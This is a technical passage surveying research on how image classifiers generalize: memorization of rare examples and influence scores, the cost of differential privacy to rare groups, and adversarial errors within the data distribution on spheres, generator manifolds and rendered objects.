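
$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]\propto n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as much data for $\alpha=2$, eight times as much for $\alpha=1.5$, and about 2,000 times as much for $\alpha=1.1$. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves an upper bound with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors, for a linear model whose inputs combine a few features whose frequencies follow a power law.

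The Zipf example has $\alpha=1$ and a finite list, so its missing mass does not fall as a power law in the sample size. Each tenfold increase in data at first removes about 20 percentage points of missing mass, and once the sample contains most of the rarest kinds, the rest disappears quickly. A power-law learning curve is weak evidence that missing kinds cause a network's errors, because more data also improves the network on kinds it has already seen.

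### Why a learner should memorize single examples

The discussion so far assumes that a learner has learned a kind of input once the sample contains one example of it. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner can do this only by memorizing the example, which means getting it right only because it was in the training sample.

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, or distinct kinds of input within the domain. For example, the class "bird" contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, but a subpopulation need not be a category people would name. The learner is given roughly how the subpopulations' frequencies are distributed, but not which subpopulation has which frequency. Feldman also assumes that for many subpopulations, the learner cannot predict the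 label well until it has trained on an example from them.

In a sample of $n$ examples from a long-tailed mixture, many kinds of input appear exactly once. Some have a frequency of about $1/n$, so learning the label from the single example will help with future inputs. Others are so rare that the learner will probably never see them again. In an artificial distribution from Feldman's paper, half the probability is spread over $n/2$ useful kinds with frequency $1/n$ each, and the other half over $n^2/2$ outlier kinds with frequency $1/n^2$ each. For $n=50{,}000$, about 9,200 useful kinds and 25,000 outlier kinds will occur exactly once in the sample, and the learner can't tell the useful kinds from the outliers. If it memorizes all 34,200, it will be right about the 9,200 useful kinds, which make up 18 percent of future inputs. Memorizing the outliers gains almost nothing, but to skip them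 the learner would need information that the sample does not contain.

In this example, 27 percent of the single examples come from useful kinds, so a kind seen once has an average frequency of about $0.27/n$. Feldman's term $\tau_1$ is this average for any distribution of frequencies:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

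Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind (not the exponent from the learning curves). Since a kind with frequency $\alpha$ occurs exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, the fraction is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it occurred once. Let $U$ be the number of single examples that the trained model gets wrong. Feldman proves that, for every learning algorithm,

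$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[U].$$

For the Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 draws, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Single examples make up 17 percent of the sample, so getting all of them wrong would add $0.17\times0.47$, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses is right a tenth of the time, so the added error is about 7 points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15 percent, because it must guess on the 17 percent of inputs whose kinds are missing from the sample. Here, not memorizing the single examples adds almost half as much error as the missing kinds do.

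The result depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman proves that if every kind is either much more common or much rarer than $1/n$, ignoring examples that are the only ones of their kind in the sample adds almost no error. When some labels are wrong, the learner should still memorize such an example as long as its observed label is more likely to be correct than any other. The error added by not memorizing it shrinks in proportion to the margin between that label's probability and the next most likely one's. If a mislabeled example comes from a common kind, the other examples of that kind reveal the correct label, and memorizing the wrong one can increase error.

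The argument is least secure when it moves from toy domains to photographs. Memorizing a photograph is useful only if it also changes the network's answers on other photographs of the same subpopulation. Feldman proves that this happens for nearest-neighbour rules, which copy the label of the most similar training example, and for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, if the subpopulations are distinct enough. For deep networks, it is a plausible assumption that still needs to be tested by experiment.

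Feldman also considers other explanations of why networks fit their training samples so closely. Work on benign overfitting shows that a perfect fit can be harmless, but in the problems it studies, a method that does not fit the noise does equally well. This work therefore does not explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit almost all of their training data. Another proposal is that gradient training runs faster when a perfect fit exists. Feldman replies that fitting random labels hardly slowed training in the experiments of the previous section, and that nearest-neighbour methods and boosting (which combines many weak classifiers) also fit their samples without gradient training.

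### Measuring memorization and influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Let $S$ be the training sample, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same sample without example $i$, and $h$ a network trained by algorithm $A$. The memorization score of example $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

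where the probabilities are over chance elements of training such as the initial weights. The influence of training example $i$ on test example $(x'_j,y'_j)$ is

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}\big[h(x'_j)=y'_j\big]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x'_j)=y'_j\big].$$

A memorization score of 1 means that the network always gets the example right when the example is in its training set and never when it isn't. Feldman's earlier paper proves that the average score equals the expected generalization gap, apart from the negligible effect of training on one fewer example. A network with a gap of 14 percentage points, like the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, therefore has an average score of about 0.14.

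Measuring one memorization score to within 0.1 takes about 100 training runs without the example, so measuring 50,000 scores directly would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training images, so about 1,400 networks had trained on any given image and about 600 had not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorization score, and the difference on a test image estimates the training image's influence on that test image. By their error bound, each estimate's typical error is at most about 0.05. The estimates describe training on 70 percent of the data, where slightly more examples are the only ones of their kind than in the full dataset.

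The influence function, which takes less computation than retraining, uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate the effect of removing an example. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of memorization research, prefer retraining when there is enough computing power. Influence functions rest on mathematical conditions that deep networks violate, and several studies found that their values correlate poorly with the effects of actually removing examples.

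About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images looked like a mixture of unusual but valid pictures, ambiguous ones and pictures with wrong labels. When Feldman and Zhang removed this 32 percent and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images. The memorized images therefore helped accuracy more than average, even though some had wrong labels. A likely reason is that most random images are easy ones that the network would classify correctly without training on them.

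More specifically, the theory predicts that many memorized examples each help with a few test examples of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Data | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
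|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then removed all the CIFAR-100 training images that belonged to such pairs, and test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. So the removed images had helped almost exclusively with the test images they were paired with, as one would expect if each represented a rare subpopulation.

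In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the images, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 training images had scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Unusual images were evidently already close to others of their class in the network's features, so most of the memorization happens before the last layer.

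### Duplicates, small effects and noise

Some of the pairs are near-duplicates. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always involve nearly identical images or photographs from one series, especially in CIFAR-100. Duplicates between training and test sets make a network look better at handling new inputs than it is. But more than 80 percent of the influences in the study were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar scenes from different series. These descriptions of the pairs are based on looking at the images, not on a systematic count.

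Duplicate images in the training sample, by contrast, both get low scores, because removing one of them changes little. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that this makes the score a good measure of how a network memorizes rare data. It also means that a rare kind of input with two or three similar training examples may produce no high-influence pair.

Even if each of the 1,641 ImageNet pairs had an influence of 0.4, together they would account for only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Influences below the threshold would add to this, but the experiment doesn't show that failing to memorize reduces accuracy as much on ImageNet as in the Zipf example.

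Feldman also responds to a 2017 experiment by Arpit and colleagues, who found that several regularizers made networks worse at fitting random labels but had little effect on their accuracy with true labels. They concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman points out that almost all of their networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly, so they could still have memorized the rare examples. Only two of the regularizers reduced training accuracy, to about 97 percent, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

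In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that the theory and the methods built on it do not distinguish valid but unusual examples from errors. This is unavoidable in Feldman's model, where the learner has only frequencies and labels, but real data contain more information. Li and colleagues describe a proposal to separate valid rare examples from outliers by checking whether independently trained networks agree on them and whether they withstand adversarial noise. If such checks work, a learner could memorize the useful examples that appear only once and skip many of the useless ones.

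### Suppressing memorization

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) reduced memorization during training and measured the effect on accuracy. They gave every training image a second, random label, chosen from 100,000 possible labels, and added a small output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the features identify the individual image. For a vision transformer trained normally on ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70 percent of the random labels correctly. The researchers then penalized the network for features that let the layer predict the random labels.

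On the full ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent. Reshuffling the random labels after every pass through the data, so that the penalty no longer targeted memorization, eliminated the gain. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class to ImageNet's roughly 1,280, the penalty lowered test accuracy. It also brought no gain on small subsets of ImageNet, although networks memorize more when they have less data. On a version of ImageNet with long-tailed class sizes, networks trained with the penalty could no longer recognize the classes with few examples.

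The results for small samples and rare classes support Feldman's theory. The gain on the full ImageNet does not show that a network can do without memorization there, because the penalty mostly moved memorization to other layers. When the penalty was applied to the last of twelve layers, memorization fell in that layer but rose in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues suppressed it in all twelve layers, test accuracy did not improve. The experiment also measures something different from Feldman's score, since an individual image can be identifiable from the network's features even if the network would have classified it correctly without training on it.

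### Recombining features seen once

Under Zipf frequencies, the missing mass seems an especially serious problem when the kinds are combinations of features, because two rare features hardly ever occur together. Zhou, Ma and Ge argue that a network can handle such a combination if it has memorized each feature separately. Their theory concerns a linear model, in which the correct output is a sum of contributions from the features present. Once the model has learned the common features, a single example can be enough to learn a rare one. If the common features in an example contribute 5 and the correct output is 8, the rare feature must contribute 3. After learning two rare features, the model can add their contributions for an input that contains both. Random errors in the training outputs carry over to every new combination of features learned from them. If these errors have variance $\sigma^2$,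 an input that combines $t$ features seen once each has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2t$, up to logarithmic factors.

Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add the digits in three handwritten images. High digits were rare in training, and every test input contained at least one 9, handwritten in a way the network had not seen. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well on combinations that were mostly new. A network that processed the three images together from its first layer did much worse.

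In a second experiment, ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each appeared exactly once in training, with an assigned value from 0 to 9. Each test input contained two of these characters together, which had never happened in training.

| Network | Test loss without weight penalty | Test loss with strong weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Images separate, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
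| Images separate, linear layer on top | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Images separate, two layers on top | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images processed together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The weight penalty raised the training loss slightly, from at most 0.003 to at most 0.05, but greatly increased the test loss of the networks that could recombine images. This fits the claim that they relied on memorized single examples, though a strong penalty also changes a network in other ways. The network that processed the images together failed even though it had also memorized its training examples, so memorization alone is not enough. The Omniglot test reused the exact training images, so it shows that a network can recombine memorized inputs but doesn't show whether it would recognize the same character in another person's handwriting.

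The share of missing combinations overstates the risk of failure for a network that can recombine features, as in the vehicle example. But success on these addition tasks is limited evidence that networks can recombine features in photographs, where the features are not on separate channels.

### What limits on memorization cost rare groups

Developers sometimes limit memorization on purpose. If a network memorizes medical records, an attacker may be able to find out whose records it trained on. Differential privacy guards against this by limiting how much any one example can change the result of training. If samples $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example, then for every set $E$ of possible outcomes,

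$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta,$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. Feldman shows that this directly limits memorization. If the rest of the sample leaves all ten classes equally likely for an example, a private network gets the example's label right with a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/10+\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.7$ and a tiny $\delta$, that is about 20 percent.

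Limiting memorization increases error more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculates the increase for groups with ten classes and Zipf frequencies when no example may have a memorization score above one half.

| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest achievable error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
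| Large and varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The small group starts with a higher error and loses more than twice as much from the limit. A large group is affected similarly if it is more varied.

Experiments with private training support this. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST, and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on SVHN, a more varied set of house numbers from street photographs. In other work that Feldman cites, the examples that only the private networks got wrong were mostly unusual ones or outliers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8$. Accuracy was much lower on unusual test images than on typical ones, whereas it was nearly the same on both without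 privacy. At $\varepsilon=8$, Feldman's limit exceeds 100 percent and so rules nothing out, which suggests that the training method itself causes the gap. To achieve privacy, the method caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise to every update. Zhang, Xie and colleagues derive error bounds for a two-layer network in which both steps weaken memorization and hurt rare examples most. These are upper bounds, which don't prove that the errors themselves differ in the same way, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

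Compressing a network so that it needs less memory and computation can also limit memorization. Feldman cites two studies by Hooker and colleagues in which compression added errors mainly on unusual examples, and more for some groups than for others. A compressed network can therefore be much worse for a rare group even when its average accuracy is almost unchanged.

Besides giving rare groups more weight in training, developers could follow Feldman's suggestions to regularize or compress less for those groups and to use a weaker privacy setting for groups that lose the most accuracy. But a weaker setting gives less protection to people in small groups, whose records a network is already more likely to memorize.

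## Errors close to inputs the network gets right

A network can misclassify an input that barely differs from one it gets right, even if both are of a kind that occurs often. Such errors can have a tiny total probability even when almost every input in the domain has one nearby. Random testing then hardly ever finds one, but a search that starts from a correctly classified input can. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Spheres*, using an artificial task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

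### Two concentric spheres

Each input in the task is a point in 500-dimensional space, in a random direction from the origin and at a distance of either 1 or 1.3. The network has to tell the two distances apart. The domain is therefore the surfaces of two spheres. A point's distance from the origin determines whether it belongs to the domain and what its label is, and a rule that compares the distance with 1.15 classifies every input correctly.

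Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors, so its error rate is very probably below one in a few million. They then searched for errors using a method they call a manifold attack, which starts from a correctly classified point and moves it in small steps that raise the network's probability for the wrong class. After each step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the origin. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label does not change and it is as likely to be drawn from the data distribution as any other point on that sphere.

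The search found errors an average of 0.18 away from the starting points. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 random points is normally more than 1.2 apart. A typical new point is also about 1.2 away from the nearest of the roughly 25 million training points on the inner sphere. So a typical input is much closer to an error than to any training point.

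This happened only in high dimensions. A network trained on 100 points in two dimensions made no errors, and the search found none in up to about 60 dimensions. The search may have missed errors, however, and a different search method later found some in similar tasks with far fewer dimensions.

### Why the nearest error is so close

A known geometric result, an isoperimetric inequality, applies to the points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong. For a given amount of error, the average distance from the other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.

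On a globe, a cap with 1 percent of the surface reaches only about 11 degrees from the pole, so most of the globe is far from it. In high dimensions the picture changes, because any single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n=500$ the standard deviation is 0.045, so nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction one picks as the pole. A cap that begins at height $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ contains a share $\Pr[Z>\alpha]$ of the sphere, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A cap with a share of $1-p$ therefore begins at $\alpha=\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since a typical point has a height near 0, the average distance $d(E)$ to the nearest error is at most about

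$$d(E)\lesssim\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For an error rate of 1 percent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$, and dividing by $\sqrt{500}=22.4$ gives 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, the result is $5.20/22.4=0.23$.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
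| 1 in 10 million | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The bound holds for every model, whatever its architecture or training method. In 500 dimensions, increasing the average distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues measured three kinds of network on this task at different stages of training, including one with a single hidden layer and another with eight layers and 29 million weights. The average distances were all close to the largest that the bound allows.

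### Accurate for the wrong reasons

The simplest of the three networks shows how a model can be almost always right with a badly wrong rule. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a rotation of the coordinates it assigns a point $z$ to the outer sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1.$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2=0.59$ and 1. But a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average coefficient.

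Suppose that half the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4. All 500 are outside the correct range, but their average is 0.8. The sum is close to 0.8 for a random point on the inner sphere and close to $0.8\times1.69=1.35$ for one on the outer sphere, so the model errs on fewer than one random point in a billion. But moving a typical point on the inner sphere by only 0.26 is enough to reach an error. The move raises the share of the squared length that comes from the coordinates with coefficient 1.2 from half to three quarters, which brings the sum to $0.75\times1.2+0.25\times0.4=1$.

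The trained network had the same flaw. After training on a fixed sample of a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues' text and one of their figure captions give different values for this network, but the estimated error rate is $10^{-11}$ or less in both. The estimate uses a normal approximation far out in the tail, where errors are too rare to check it by counting. When the network was trained on an unlimited stream of new points instead, all its coefficients were correct.

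In another run, the researchers started the network with correct coefficients and continued training. The average loss on test points kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again, and the worst loss rose sharply. Training minimizes the average loss, which in high dimensions can fall even as the network's rule becomes wrong in some directions.

### Other classifiers for the same task

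The bound links distance to error rate, but it does not rule out a low enough error rate. The rule that compares a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 makes no errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that this rule also withstands every change smaller than 0.15, even one that moves the point off its sphere.

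A learner can get close to this without knowing the formula. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link any two sample points that are less than about 1.49 apart. Points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so nearly all of them are linked. Points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and points on different spheres about 1.64, so the outer points have no links. The classifier assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it joins the linked group, and a small change to the point rarely alters the result. Garg and colleagues prove that the share of points on which this classifier fails shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This agrees with the bound, which allows large distances when the error rate is that small. The method works because distances on a high-dimensional sphere are so uniform, but distances between real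 images are much less regular.

Głuch and Urbanke start instead from an existing classifier with a low error rate $\delta$. They divide the space into small random cells and give each cell the label that the classifier assigns to most of the data in it, which corrects isolated errors. In $n$ dimensions, the share of inputs within $\epsilon$ of an error of the new classifier is at most about $2\delta$ plus a term proportional to $\epsilon n$. The guarantee therefore covers only changes that shrink in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the bound for the spheres.

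These methods show that the data do not make the nearby errors on the spheres unavoidable, and that the errors come from the task combined with how ordinary networks learn it.

### Searching a generator's latent space

For images, nobody has a formula like the constant distance from the origin to keep a search inside the domain. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used an image generator instead. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and small changes to the code usually produce another realistic image. The images it can produce serve as an approximation of the data manifold. The search takes a test image, finds its latent code $z$, and looks for a small change $\zeta$ that makes the classifier $f$ as wrong as possible:

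$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta.$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ the largest change allowed to any number in the code.

Altering an image of a handwritten 5 can turn it into a 6, and a classifier that answers "6" is then right. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an altered image $\tilde{x}$ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and the original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true distribution, $p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})$ for every other label $y'$. The true probabilities are unknown, so they trained a separate generator for each class and assumed that the generator for 5s produces only 5s.

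They also built a data set in which the generator is exact. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts, and the search can vary only those amounts. On this set and on three sets of real images (handwritten characters, clothing and faces), the search found on-manifold errors, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These errors were much harder to find than errors caused by pixel noise. When the search could change any pixel, it nearly always left the manifold, in a direction almost perpendicular to it.

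Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error and the success rate of the latent-space search fell together. The relationship was clear for letters and handwritten characters and weaker for clothing, where the generator's images were less realistic. The success rate of pixel noise hardly changed with test error. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, because on-manifold errors have non-zero probability and so are ordinary errors that a random test could have found.

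On-manifold errors are generalization errors on the spheres too, and the search found them near typical points even though the test error was too small to measure. Lower test error makes such errors harder to find, but a test error near zero does not mean there are none.

Latent-space searches also succeed more easily on some tasks than on others. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used images from a known generative process, so the researchers could check whether an altered image had kept its true label. Their latent-space search had only limited success, and moving an image far enough in that space sometimes made it easier to classify.

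### Small changes of camera and light

Madan and colleagues rendered images from three-dimensional models instead of using a learned generator, so they knew the data distribution exactly. They took 40 models from each of 11 object categories and rendered each model 1,000 times, producing nearly half a million images. The objects had no surface texture, and the background was constant. Ten numbers set the camera's position, the point it was aimed at, its tilt and its field of view. Each image had one to four lights, and eleven more numbers described each light. They drew all these numbers from fixed ranges, mostly uniformly, so no viewpoint was rare.

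Their method, CMA-Search, needs only the network's outputs. For the camera it works as follows:

1. Start from the camera settings of an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw several new settings at random from a normal distribution centred on the current ones, and render an image for each.
3. Stop if the network misclassifies one of these images.
4. Otherwise, pick the settings that gave the correct category the lowest probability, and use them to update the centre and shape of the normal distribution.
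5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

The search stays within the ranges used for training, so any error it finds could have been drawn from the data distribution. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified images from which the search finds an error.

| Network | Accuracy on new images | Attack rate, camera | Mean camera change | Attack rate, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased convolutional | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
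| Shift-invariant convolutional | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled (transformer) | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
| ViT (transformer) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

For ResNet18, the search found an error starting from 71 percent of the images, after changing the camera by an average of 1.83 percent of its range. For the transformer ViT, it found one starting from 85 percent. When the search changed the lighting instead, it needed larger changes and succeeded less often. Two of the convolutional networks were designed to handle shifts within the picture, but small changes of viewpoint still caused them to make errors.

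These networks are far less accurate than the one that learned the spheres. ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of random images and ViT misclassifies 42 percent, so even random views near a correct one would often include an error. The camera attack rate also rises almost steadily as accuracy falls, which fits the relationship that Stutz and colleagues found. The experiment shows that errors within the distribution are common and close to correctly classified images, but it does not show a nearly perfect image classifier with hidden errors. The attack rates are rough because each comes from ten rounds of 20 images.

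### How much data it takes

To study nearly perfect classifiers, Madan and colleagues used a simpler task. Every coordinate is a random number, between −10 and 10 in the first class and between 20 and 40 in the second, so a single coordinate tells the classes apart. The trained networks were more than 99 percent accurate on new points, but for most training sample sizes, CMA-Search found an error within the distribution from nearly every starting point. It found errors even in tasks with only five dimensions.

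The point with every coordinate at 10 lies in the corner of the first class nearest to the other class, but a random sample contains no points from that corner. With 100 dimensions, the coordinates of a random point in the first class average close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so an average above 5 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean. The network therefore has to extrapolate to that corner from training points elsewhere.

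As the training set grew, the nearest errors moved farther from the starting points. Beyond a critical size, many of them lay outside the distribution, so the attack rate fell. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data required almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough.

Near the critical size, only some networks were robust. Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and varied one source of randomness at a time.

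| What varied | Mean attack rate |
|---|---|
| Random choices in the search | 14% |
| Random order of training steps | 22% |
| Training points, newly drawn | 8% |
| Initial weights | 99% |

The network became robust when training started from the original initial weights, even on a new sample, but almost never did from other initial weights, even with the same training points. The 100,000 points were therefore enough to learn a robust solution, but training from most initial weights did not find one. This is another case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

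### Spikes or misplaced boundaries

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations of errors within the distribution. One is that poor regularization may leave the learned function with narrow spikes of error scattered throughout each class, which a preference for smoother functions would remove. The other is that the true class boundary is hard to locate. The learned function may be smooth but switch classes in the wrong place, because a finite sample contains almost no points near the true boundary. The number of places where the class changes can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions, so finding them all would take more and more data.

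To test whether the errors came from a misplaced boundary or from scattered spikes, they plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space of the simple task. One axis ran from a correctly classified point to a nearby error, and the other ran in a random perpendicular direction. In every slice, the errors formed one continuous region next to the edge of the class, which favours a misplaced boundary. The network with squared units from the spheres task also supports this explanation, since its boundary is a smooth ellipsoid and still lies on the wrong side of many points.

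Closeness to the true boundary cannot fully explain these errors, because every point on the inner sphere is equally close to the other class, exactly 0.3 from the outer sphere. The errors occur there because the learned boundary is wrong in some directions, and in 500 dimensions even a small set of errors is close to nearly every point on the sphere.

Better regularization could help. An inductive bias toward equal coefficients would have solved the spheres task with little data, since many solutions in the correct range have equal coefficients. General smoothness is not enough, but a bias that matches the structure of the task can make up for missing data. The effect of the initial weights also suggests that the learner's biases matter as well as the training sample.

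The evidence is weaker for the rendered objects. Nobody can draw comparable slices, because the true boundary between two object categories is hard to define. The misclassified images were spread over the whole range of camera settings with no clear pattern. That could fit either explanation, because a small change in the settings may move an image a long way relative to the boundary.

### Training on the errors

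Retraining a network on the errors a search finds may not stop the search from finding more. In the simple task with 100 dimensions, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors from CMA-Search to 100,000 random training points and retrained the network, but the search still found errors from every starting point. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error, especially when there were few training images.

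The two experiments measured different outcomes. In the simple task, test error was already close to zero, and the experiment tested whether a new search could still find any error. Stutz and colleagues' networks made ordinary errors that training could reduce, and average error can fall without every error disappearing.

The methods also differed. Madan and colleagues added a fixed list of errors made by an earlier network, and retraining can remove those while leaving or creating others. Stutz and colleagues searched for new errors against the current network throughout training:

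$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_i+\zeta);w),y_i\big),$$

where $w$ are the network's weights and $z_i$ is the latent code of training image $i$.

The number of dimensions probably matters most. The search in the letters task varies six numbers, and the learned generators have ten. Repeated searches can cover much of a space that small. A cube in 100 dimensions has about $10^{30}$ corners, and 20,000 examples can represent almost none of them. If robustness in 20 dimensions takes around 100,000 points, the hundredfold increase means 100 dimensions would take around 10 million, so 120,000 points is far too few. Madan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the added errors amount to a slightly larger sample from the same distribution.

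On-manifold training also depends on the quality of the generator. The gain was large for letters, where the manifold was known, substantial for handwritten characters, and small for clothing and faces. For handwritten characters and clothing, Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator with shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, which they could safely assume would not change the label. Choosing the most damaging transformation for each image lowered test error more than choosing transformations at random, and it restored the gain for clothing. *Manifold attack* (2020) creates its examples differently and also reports better generalization and better resistance to adversarial noise.

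### Do the results carry over to photographs?

The spheres bound does not hold for every distribution. Gilmer and colleagues showed this by constructing artificial error sets for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. A set that cuts off 1 percent of the images along the direction of greatest variation is, on average, 6.59 away from an image. Another set, along a direction with little variation, contains only 0.01 percent of the images but is on average just 0.084 away. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 percent, and the nearest error the researchers could find was 1.3 away on average. For a network trained to resist adversarial noise, the figures were 1.4 percent and 5.0. The second network made twice as many errors, but they were almost four times as far away, which the bound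 would rule out if MNIST were shaped like a sphere.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumptions of a more general theorem on larger images. The theorem concerns points in a cube with sides of length 1. If a class takes up less than half the cube under the classifier's labelling, a random member of the class is misclassified or has a differently classified point within distance $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

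$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

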